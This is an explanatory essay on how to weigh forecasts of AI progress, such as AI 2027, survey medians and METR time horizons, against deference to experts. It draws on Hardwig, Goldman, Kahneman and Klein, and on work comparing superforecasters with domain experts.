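# Forecasting AI scenarios and deferring to experts

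## What are scenario forecasts, and what is deference to experts?

Most people who have to make decisions based on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) cannot predict it themselves. They can defer to experts, which means adopting an expert's conclusion because the expert holds it, without checking the reasons. Or they can rely on explicit forecasts, which include probabilities, mathematical models and scenario forecasts. A scenario forecast is a dated, concrete account of how events may unfold, offered as a prediction that can be checked. Some people want rigorous forecasting to replace much of the current deference to experts. Others think AI changes too fast for forecasts to deserve that much trust.

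Suppose a government has to decide whether to prepare now for AI that automates AI research. The worry is that AI systems will help produce better AI systems, which will then do more of the research, until progress is too fast for anyone to oversee. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on this for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants disagreed widely about how likely such a feedback loop is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now. The government could prepare by making companies disclose how much of their research AI does, or by drawing up emergency plans for a sudden jump in capability.

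The participants also doubted that new data would settle the argument. Someone who expects a plateau can say that the tasks AI has mastered so far were the easy ones, and someone who expects an explosion can blame any bottleneck on poor software tooling. So the official in charge can't just wait for more evidence.

### What the official has to go on

An expert's verdict is the quickest thing to get. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) writes that he reluctantly believes AI systems are on their way to doing AI research from end to end. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he is a domain expert, a person with professional knowledge of a field, whether or not they have a record of predicting it. He sets out his evidence at length, so a reader could check it. An official with one free afternoon probably won't, and will accept the verdict because Clark can see inside a leading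 laboratory. His company also has a commercial interest in people believing him.

A survey median reduces that problem by drawing on many people's answers. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. A spread of probability over dates like this is called a timeline.

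That timeline is for something other than the automation of AI research, which is what the official asked about. AI could automate AI research and still be a mediocre lawyer. Small differences in what is being forecast can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and the human authors checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between events that sound nearly the same.

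Crowd forecasts react faster than surveys. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They caution that a forecasting site needs questions that someone can eventually mark right or wrong, which narrows what is being forecast and probably makes the dates earlier.

The forecast closest to the official's problem comes from a small pilot by METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute. They questioned 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters had either placed in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency or shown high accuracy on a public forecasting site. Participants estimated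 the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress was measured in "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with gains from better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

The direction of that gap is typical. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar numbers, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

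The pilot also gave the official a milestone to watch for, which is AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. When METR asked both groups to suppose this had happened, their medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. With 18 participants, this is suggestive at best. The "experts" were also an odd sample, chosen for research experience or experience in forecasting AI, and only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science.

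With a model, the official can see where the number comes from. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of the feedback loop takes assumptions about how readily AI can substitute for human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how quickly training becomes more efficient, and produces a distribution over how long the acceleration takes. Sarma and colleagues note that under a wide range of assumptions, only a few years may separate AI that slightly speeds up research from AI that can fully replace the researchers, and that a few poorly known inputs dominate the result. The official can at least dispute those inputs, which is hard to do with a median.

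Davidson later co-founded Forethought, a small research group started in mid-2024, with Max Dalton, Will MacAskill and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. It studies how to navigate a possibly rapid transition to AI far more capable than people, including who controls an automated military. When the founders announced the group, they thought AI research might well be mostly automated in two to eight years.

Finally, some forecasts are written as scenarios. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues. It is a narrative with dated events about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up the company's research until they surpass humans at every task during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors include a competitive forecaster and a well-known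 blogger.

A story like this shows the official the order of events. Early in the story's 2026, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. This factor of 1.5 is the company's AI R&D uplift, which measures how much AI tools speed up AI research and development. The story also shows a consequence that a probability alone would not. A rival who steals the model also gets the speed-up, so security has to improve before automation gets far, and at OpenBrain it hasn't.

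### Two ways to predict, and one much-used yardstick

Psychologists who study prediction, most notably Daniel Kahneman, distinguish an inside view from an outside view. Someone taking the inside view predicts from the details of the case, for example by reasoning that AI writes code, that AI research consists largely of code, and that the research will therefore accelerate. The outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. Some observers at the Georgetown workshop took this view when they compared AI research tools to earlier conveniences, such as modern programming languages in place of machine code, which made programmers faster without causing an intelligence explosion.

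That set of similar cases is the reference class, and choosing it is most of the difficulty. Sarma and colleagues mention both the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, and ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Neither "general-purpose technology" nor "software" is obviously the wrong label for AI, but an official who chooses the first would expect to have decades to prepare, while one who chooses the second would expect to have almost no time.

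Much of the quantitative argument about AI relies on the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a three-hour horizon can do tasks that would take a skilled person three hours, though the system itself may take more or less time. A system's horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and people who expect automated research soon often start by extrapolating that trend.

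### Scoring a forecast

People can score forecasts, which they can rarely do with verdicts. The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions a forecaster has answered. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. For a forecast of 80%, the two possible scores are

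$$(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04 \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad (0.8-0)^2 = 0.64 \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who can't beat 0.25 has added nothing.

Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence can expect worse (higher) scores under this rule. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% can expect to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who says 100% can expect 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20.

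Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Calibration is desirable, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. For example, someone who gives heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated.

To apply the Brier score to the METR pilot, we can treat each group's median as a single forecast. If no threefold acceleration comes before 2029, the experts' 20% scores 0.04 and the superforecasters' 8% scores about 0.006, which are both excellent. If the acceleration does come, they score 0.64 and about 0.85, which are both terrible. One question is very little evidence about whom to trust. Judging that takes dozens of questions, and the largest ones about AI come up only once. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved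 forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Scenario forecasts and scenario planning

Strategists wrote scenarios long before anyone wrote them about AI. Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND in the 1950s, described in detail how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow, so that planners would think about events they preferred to ignore. In the early 1970s, before the 1973 oil shock, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell presented its managers with several contrasting futures, including one in which the price of oil rose sharply. Wack wanted the managers to ask whether Shell's plans would survive each future, and he didn't need them to believe in any single one.

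Scenario planning means writing several contrasting futures to test plans against, without claiming that any of them is likely. Sarma and colleagues want policymakers to use AI forecasts in much the same way. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

A scenario forecast is meant to predict what will happen. *AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to judge it by its dates, but less fair to treat 2027 as its median date for AGI. In November 2025 its authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. To take invented numbers, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, give every other year less, and put more than half of the total after 2029. That forecaster's best single guess would be 2027, even though it would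 probably be wrong.

AI 2027 blurs the distinction between a planning scenario and a forecast a little. It calls predicting superhuman AI an "impossible task" but defends the attempt as useful for planning, comparing it to the US military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. It also includes a second ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises. An official can reasonably use the text for planning while rejecting its dates. But someone who cites it as evidence that AGI is near is using it as a forecast, so the accuracy of its dates matters.

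A scenario can be broken into separate questions. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a Metaculus tournament that does this for the AI 2027 scenario, so that a crowd can put its own probabilities on developments that bear on it.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for forecasting tend to shift between three positions of increasing strength. The first is that forecasts should inform decisions, the second is that they should outweigh expert opinion when the two conflict, and the third is that they should replace expert opinion. An official who accepts the first considers both Clark's essay and the METR numbers. One who accepts the second still considers both, but gives the numbers more weight if they conflict with Clark's view. One who accepts the third uses the numbers without consulting Clark.

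The first claim requires only that forecasts carry some information. It also leaves the official with much to decide. Sarma and colleagues treat forecasts as one input alongside values, feasible options, constraints and tolerance for risk, and note that two people who accept the same forecast may choose differently. An 8% chance of threefold acceleration could easily justify a cheap emergency plan without justifying an expensive one.

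Supporting the second claim requires comparing track records, ideally on the same questions, and some reason to think that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. The third claim requires forecasts that don't rely on experts, which are hard to find. *AI 2027* drew on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work, and the Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures are largely experts' probabilities. The claims are worth separating because a good objection to the third, such as this one, doesn't weaken the first.

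The word "replace" is also a problem because an official who adopts the superforecasters' 8% without working through their reasons is deferring just as much as one who adopts Clark's verdict. The basis for the trust has changed from a credential to a track record or a method. That may well be an improvement, since outsiders can check a track record, but few readers of a forecast do. The introduction to *AI 2027* mentions that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions have held up well and that his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard. Those are reasons to defer to them, and perhaps good ones.

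This kind of deference is easy to miss because a number looks calculated even when the person quoting it calculated nothing. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quote AI timelines had formed their own view, and that everything the rest knew might come from the same ten or so people. If so, five advisers who tell an official "2035" may all be repeating the same opinion from the same source. Clarke proposed that people say how they got their number. He gives an example of partial deference from someone who spent half an hour putting their own estimates into a published model, got a median of 2030, and admits to not knowing whether they believe all of the model's assumptions.

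## When is it reasonable to defer to experts, and does AI qualify?

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that such a belief can still be rational. The layperson has no medical evidence for it, but has evidence that experts did the research and know how to do it. For Hardwig, it is enough to have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for the belief, even if the layperson couldn't repeat or assess the research and might not understand it.

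Scientists rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If knowing something required checking everything oneself, nobody, including the paper's authors, would have known the result.

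Hardwig concludes that it's sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who gets conflicting medical opinions shouldn't read up a little and then make their own diagnosis. Laypeople can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether an objection is any good, so laypeople may have to drop an objection that still seems right to them.

An official preparing for automated AI research can't simply defer to Jack Clark about when to expect it, as they could defer to a cardiologist about heart disease. Hardwig allows exceptions to deferring to experts, and all of them apply to AI forecasting. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the answer, as Clark does. Someone who can't find out who the experts are can't defer to them. And when the best experts disagree, Hardwig tells the layperson to suspend judgement or, failing that, to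 form a belief on an admittedly nonrational basis. An official with a budget to allocate can't suspend judgement for long. Spreading probability over several dates seems better, though Hardwig writes mostly in terms of believing a claim or not.

On Hardwig's account, experts deserve trust because long, systematic inquiry makes them less likely to be wrong, which holds only for questions that inquiry can help to answer. Thirty years of studying a fair roulette wheel wouldn't help anyone guess the next number. Hardwig adds that a chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence. If an official quotes an adviser who got a date from a forecaster, the official is assuming that someone at the end of the chain has good grounds for that date, and it isn't obvious that anyone has them.

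### Choosing between experts

Hardwig has little advice for a layperson facing two experts who contradict each other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thinks a novice can do better than blind trust. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records.

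A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true, but can watch experts debate it. If one expert answers every point and the other keeps leaving points unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice is judging the expert's performance and not the claim. He admits that this is delicate, since a well-coached witness can look better informed than a real authority. Public debates about AI have plenty of fluent speakers on both sides, so I wouldn't expect an official to learn much about who knows more this way.

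Credentials are easier to check, but they don't certify skill at long-range AI forecasting. A doctorate in machine learning shows that established researchers think someone has mastered their methods for building AI, which aren't methods for predicting when it will arrive. "Superforecaster" is also a credential, but it certifies accuracy on questions that mostly resolve within about a year.

An expert's interests can strongly affect their conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. With AI, the people who know most about unreleased systems often own shares in the company that makes them. Goldman also worries about biases that a whole research community shares, such as a habit of overstating its findings to attract funding. Outsiders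 will have trouble spotting these biases, because the other experts they might ask share them. The same worry applies to groups that study AI risk, because they depend on donors who think the risk is serious.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. His example is the prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could judge it, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can see whether it was right. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, novices can conclude that this person knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy. They can then extend some trust to people that person trains or recommends.

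People will eventually be able to check AI forecasts in the same way, but often too late to help the official. Once anyone can see whether AI has automated AI research, the time to prepare for it will have passed. Until then, the official can only score forecasters on smaller questions that resolve sooner and hope that their skill carries over to the larger ones.

### Regularity and feedback

Whether skill carries over depends on how people acquire it. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement, and the psychologist Gary Klein for studying experts who judge well, such as fire commanders. After spending several years trying to find out where they disagreed, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions: the environment must be regular enough to provide valid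 cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with fast, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that they were relying on real cues, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. The nurses had seen many sick infants and had soon found out which ones were infected.

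Stock pickers fail the regularity condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same category. They cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which highly educated specialists forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers, and they attribute this to the task itself. As an example, they ask the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which would have changed the twentieth century greatly and in ways nobody could have predicted.

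How regular AI progress is depends on how far ahead one looks. Over a year or two, there are trends to learn from, such as the growth in METR's time horizons. An environment can be regular even if individual outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because good players reliably find better bets, even though they lose many hands. But the date at which AI automates its own research also depends on investment, regulation, wars and whether current methods keep working, so predicting it is much more like making a long-range political forecast than like a nurse's judgement about an infant.

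Long-range AI prediction does worse on feedback. A nurse learns an infant's outcome within days and then sees another infant. AGI has never arrived, so forecasters have had no chance to learn which signs precede it. People who predict benchmark scores get feedback within months and could become skilled at it. But Kahneman and Klein warn that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Skill at predicting benchmarks may similarly not extend to predicting the date of AGI, and forecasters may not notice where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to this, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

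A defender of AI forecasting could object that all this is about intuition, while the better timelines come from explicit models. Kahneman and Klein do support formal methods, citing a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared predictions by mechanical rules with those by professionals. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals were more accurate in 8, and the rest were roughly ties. In noisy environments, a rule can pick up weak regularities and apply them consistently, which people don't.

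However, building such a rule requires many similar past cases, and the rule becomes obsolete if circumstances change too much. A bank that scores loans has thousands of earlier loans to learn from. A model of AI takeoff has no earlier takeoffs, so its author has to choose many of the inputs by judgement, and the two conditions apply again to that judgement. Readers can dispute those inputs, but they don't have the same grounds for trusting the model as they do for trusting a loan-scoring rule.

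So long-range AI prediction fails the feedback condition outright and meets the regularity condition only over short periods. That is a reason to distrust everyone's timelines, including one's own, but not to favour generalist forecasters over AI researchers or vice versa.

### A subject without a field

Some people would say that the official has been looking for the wrong kind of expert. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky argued that no field of experts is devoted to the question of when transformative AI (AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future) will arrive. At the time he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had commissioned several reports on the subject. The work involved comparing AI models with brains, extrapolating the cost of training, estimating the odds of explosive economic growth and reviewing the history of AI hype, and no single job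 or degree covers all of that.

He also doubted that forecasting transformative AI suits an academic field. It seemed to him more like running an election model than doing political science, and more like trading in financial markets than doing economics.

Karnofsky particularly disagreed with relying only on AI researchers, though they look like the obvious substitute. He compared it to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. He wrote that such companies "have part of the picture", but that forecasting is a different activity from building things. He also saw signs that AI researchers weren't thinking very hard about the matter.

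The reply to Karnofsky starts from a point he concedes. Just as an oil company knows where it will drill next year, people who build AI know which methods have stopped working, what the next training run will cost and how well an unreleased model performs. Outsiders mostly learn these things later or never. I'd trust an engineer at an AI laboratory over a panel of economists on questions like whether AI will be writing most of that laboratory's code in twelve months. The engineer's advantage is smaller for questions about the more distant future and for those that depend more on what firms, voters and governments do.

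Karnofsky's argument also predates much of the work it would now have to cover. METR measures AI capabilities, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel, and Forethought studies the AI transition. This looks like the beginnings of a field, but it is still small, many of its members know each other, and it is too new to have a track record on the most important questions.

Karnofsky gave three reasons not to ignore the subject until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached a consensus, as climate scientists have, though he sympathised with the worry that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. First, there may not be time to wait. If emissions had only recently taken off, it would have been a bad idea to wait decades for climate science to develop. Second, he argued that taking the hypothesis seriously is the best way to attract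 people who can refute it. Third, anyone who insists on a consensus for everything will never be early to notice an important problem.

I find the point about time the most convincing, because it doesn't require anyone to believe Karnofsky's numbers. He gave a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The official only has to accept that doing nothing is also a decision. But a reader who adopts his 10% after skimming his summary has deferred to Karnofsky, even though outside experts reviewed most of the reports behind it.

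### Larsen's argument against deferring to superforecasters

If AI researchers are the wrong people to ask, generalists with good prediction records may seem the natural choice. Thomas Larsen, one of the co-authors of *AI 2027*, has argued that their views on AI and its risks should move us hardly at all. He accepts four main grounds for deferring to someone:

- they have a visibly good record in the exact domain, since people with good views on their own subject often have crazy ones elsewhere
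- their profession selects strongly for being right, as mathematics does, because other mathematicians can verify a proof
- they keep making sound arguments that change your mind, in which case you can trust their conclusions even where you can't follow every step
- they are much more intelligent than you and are probably being honest

Larsen thinks superforecasters on AI fail all four. He says they have repeatedly and massively underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. He also thinks becoming a superforecaster selects for accuracy much less strongly than becoming a mathematician, and for intelligence no more strongly than a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission test. The arguments he has heard from them were mostly outside views, such as that new technologies have rarely threatened humanity with extinction. He considers these weak because superintelligent AI would be more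 like a new and smarter species than another technology. He concedes that he hasn't talked with many superforecasters about AI.

The forecasting company Good Judgment has published 17 superforecasters' reviews of a long report on the risk from power-seeking AI. Anyone who plans to defer to superforecasters could first spend an hour reading the reviews.

One critic replied that Larsen's standard is too strict for this subject. Predicting the effects of AI takes knowledge of regulation, how technologies spread and the technology itself, and nobody has a verified record in all three. So "domain expert" often just means someone with strong inside views about something complicated. And if there is no good way to verify who is right, that weakens Larsen's own inside view as much as the superforecasters'. A somewhat independent signal pooled from several people is probably still better than any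 single inside view, even an expert's.

The critic accepted that superforecasters' record on AI benchmarks counts against them and should shift some trust to the people who did better, but asked how much. Correctly predicting that AI would pass a set of exams doesn't show that someone is right about extinction.

The critic also said Larsen's argument was circular, because he judges the superforecasters' reasoning by his own ideas of good reasoning about AI, which they dispute, and then uses that judgment to dismiss them.

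Larsen answered that he doesn't think detailed arguments make base rates obsolete. He thinks most of the effort goes into choosing the right base rate, which means deciding whether AI belongs with new technologies or with new species. He agreed that he was starting from his own views to dismiss theirs, but denied that this was circular. One legitimate reason to defer to people is that they make correct arguments, but he can only assess that using his own judgment, and he doesn't think they make correct arguments here. There might be other reasons to defer to them, which he had addressed separately.

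I think this answer works, but in fewer cases than it seems to. Larsen is entitled to judge the arguments himself, since everyone has to. But someone who finds only congenial arguments sound will defer only to people who already agree with them, and deference is most useful for correcting errors we can't see ourselves. So his "basically no update" has to rest mainly on the track record, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste in arguments. Larsen's test also suits him better than it suits the official, because he has studied AI closely enough to have an opinion on which base rate is right, while an official who hasn't is in the position of Hardwig's patient.

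*Are very low p(doom) estimates epistemically justifiable?* takes the more moderate position that we should defer less to superforecasters on long-range questions but still give their views some weight ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Superforecasters might do well on short-range questions partly by ignoring rare, drastic events, which would make them less accurate on long-range ones. But ignoring superforecasters altogether would be justified only if forecasting practice made people worse at long-range questions than people with no practice, which seems implausible.

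### Why a hundred experts can count as three

The critic's case depends on somewhat independent signals, which are rarer than they look. When the official's five advisers all say "2035", the value of their agreement depends on how each arrived at that date.

Goldman shows this with a little probability theory. Call the claim H, and suppose that one expert, X, endorses it. How far X's word should move the official depends on how much likelier X is to endorse H if it is true than if it is false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the official should multiply that ratio by another one:

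$$\frac{P(X \text{ endorses } H \mid H)}{P(X \text{ endorses } H \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \text{ endorses } H \mid X \text{ does},\ H)}{P(Y \text{ endorses } H \mid X \text{ does},\ \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that X endorses H with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if it's false. The first ratio is then 4, and an official who began at 50% should move to 80%. If Y is equally reliable and reaches a view independently, the second ratio is also 4, the product is 16, and the official should move to about 94%. But if Y simply repeats whatever X says, then once X has endorsed H, Y will endorse it with probability 1 whether or not it's true. The second ratio is then 1, and the official should stay at 80%. The same holds if Y repeats X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to repeat X when X is right than when X is wrong.

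Y doesn't have to avoid X. If Y listens to X's reasons, looks for flaws that X never considered and finds none that hold up, Y's agreement adds some evidence that X is right, because Y might have caught a mistake.

For numerical estimates, such as dates, the effect has a simple formula. Suppose n experts each make an estimate, their errors all have the same variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

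$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

With m independent experts, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For 100 experts and r = 0.3, m is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding another 900 experts barely raises m, which can never exceed 1/r, or 3.33 here, because averaging cancels only the errors that experts don't share. Two people who are as accurate as these experts, but whose errors are unrelated to each other, give an m of 2, more than half the value for the hundred.

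Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out limits on how much information dependent sources can provide, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call the result surprising in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* and say that an extra correlated expert usually adds "very little".

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the right number for AI timelines could be higher or lower. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* mentions large differences between fields in how much experts agree. But AI experts could easily make the same mistakes, because they read the same papers, extrapolate the same METR chart and often work for the same few companies. Forecasters' errors also become correlated if they read each other's comments or look at the crowd's median before answering, so a site with two thousand users may contain far fewer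 than two thousand independent opinions.

The formula also depends on extreme errors being rare enough for averaging to work well. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared expert forecasts with the true values once these were known, and found that the percentage errors had very fat tails, meaning that some were enormous. He also found that agreement among the experts on a panel didn't predict how well the panel performed. An official therefore shouldn't treat close agreement among experts' timelines as evidence that the timelines are accurate.

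### What deference costs a group, and the case for modesty

Deference can create this kind of correlation where none existed. Suppose three forecasters study AI separately, and their own evidence points to 2030, 2040 and 2050. The first announces 2030. The second averages that with her own 2040 and announces 2035. The third averages both announced dates with his own 2050 and announces 2038. The official hears three dates within eight years of each other, averaging about 2034, but the evidence behind them spans twenty years and averages 2040. Each forecaster was being reasonably humble, but together they hid most of their disagreement and gave the first forecast extra weight. If more people join in this way, the result is a deference cascade, in which each new forecast mostly repeats the earlier ones.

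Larsen objects to deference on these grounds as well. He thinks that if everyone constantly adjusts to everyone else, there will be fewer new ideas and more groupthink. He also expects people to hold vaguer beliefs than the person who first thought of them, because arguments lose detail when passed on. He would have people say what they think without adjusting for others' opinions, even if that makes the average statement less accurate, because listeners would learn more from it.

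Willard (1990), in *Authority*, saw a similar dilemma in public decision-making generally. It is reasonable to presume that the authorities are right, but deferring to them cuts off debate. Willard didn't think telling individuals to master every complex subject was a satisfactory solution, and for AI it plainly isn't. Someone who wanted a fully independent timeline would have to learn machine learning, ignore all existing forecasts and build a model of computing power from scratch.

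There is also a principled case for epistemic modesty, which means giving real weight to other competent people's views even when your own reasoning leads to a different conclusion. If someone as able and well informed as you reaches a different answer, one of you has made a mistake, and holding one of the answers yourself is no evidence that the other person is wrong. Larsen's critic thinks that when people find no clear expert, they are too quick to give their own inside view more weight. Inside views can also come from groupthink, because people's social circles affect which objections they hear. Modesty can go too far, though, since someone who refused to hold any view that an equally competent person disputes would have almost no views about the future of AI.

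Much of this disagreement goes away if people argue from their inside view but act in a way that partly reflects the outside view, as the critic suggests. In the example above, the third forecaster could say that his own evidence points to 2050, but that after hearing the others he is planning for 2038. This would give listeners his independent evidence while still letting him benefit from theirs.

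In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke proposes a version of this for people who have no evidence of their own. They can say that they are using the timelines of Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known forecasting report, because she seems to have thought about timelines the most. Or they can say that they have no independent view and don't know whom to defer to. Clarke worries that otherwise people will become too sure of their timelines, circles of friends will converge on a date for no good reason, and nobody will check whether their way of deferring makes sense.

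Clarke also wants listeners to ask where a number came from. An official who learns that several advisers took their date from the same report can read it.

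## Who has predicted AI progress better, experts or trained forecasters?

The idea that trained generalists can out-predict experts comes from politics, where people scored predictions long before anyone did so for AI. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would come next. Tim Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that such disagreement made it unclear what the word "expert" meant.

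Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, then compared the estimates with what happened. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts did worse than someone who gave each answer a one-third chance, and worse than formulas that extrapolated recent trends. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves.

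This was a reason to distrust expert forecasts, though it didn't tell anyone whom to trust instead. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, as technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, note, nobody had yet identified any skilled amateurs to compare the experts with. (Arb is a research consultancy, and the other two names are forum usernames.)

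Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found the skilled amateurs through a tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011, in which teams competed to forecast world events. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, had thousands of volunteers. Each year the project called its most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and had them work together. They stayed accurate in later years, which they wouldn't have done if they had just been lucky. Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. This result is cited here from the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, which adds that AI systems may now match superforecasters.

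### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

The most repeated claim about superforecasters is that they beat US intelligence analysts, who could read secret reports, by about 30%. It reached the public through a leak to a newspaper columnist, and a 2017 paper by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues repeated it. The Arb review traced the claim to a study by Goldstein and colleagues, but that study doesn't support it.

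Goldstein's team compared forecasts on 139 geopolitical questions. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where analysts traded on outcomes and the price served as the forecast. The volunteers' forecasts came from the most accurate of about twenty ways of combining them. It took the latest forecasts from selected volunteers and gave more weight to those with good records, relevant expertise and favourable psychological profiles. Then it "extremised" the result, which means pushing it towards 0 or 1. One common formula for this is

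$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}, \qquad a>1.$$

Extremising with a = 2 turns a pooled forecast of 70% into 84%. The reasoning is that if several people all lean towards yes based on different evidence, their combined evidence is stronger than their average forecast suggests. If the event happens, extremising improves the Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.02, although no forecaster has learned anything new.

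Much of the 30% seems to come from this kind of processing. The prediction market for the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market, while a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Few analysts traded in their market, which probably made its prices less accurate. Goldstein and colleagues also chose the winning method after seeing the scores, though they replied that several other methods came within 2% of it.

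The study didn't test superforecasters separately. A commenter on the Arb review pointed out that the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool, and the review was corrected. Good Judgment has since written that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that imprecise language on its own website added to the confusion.

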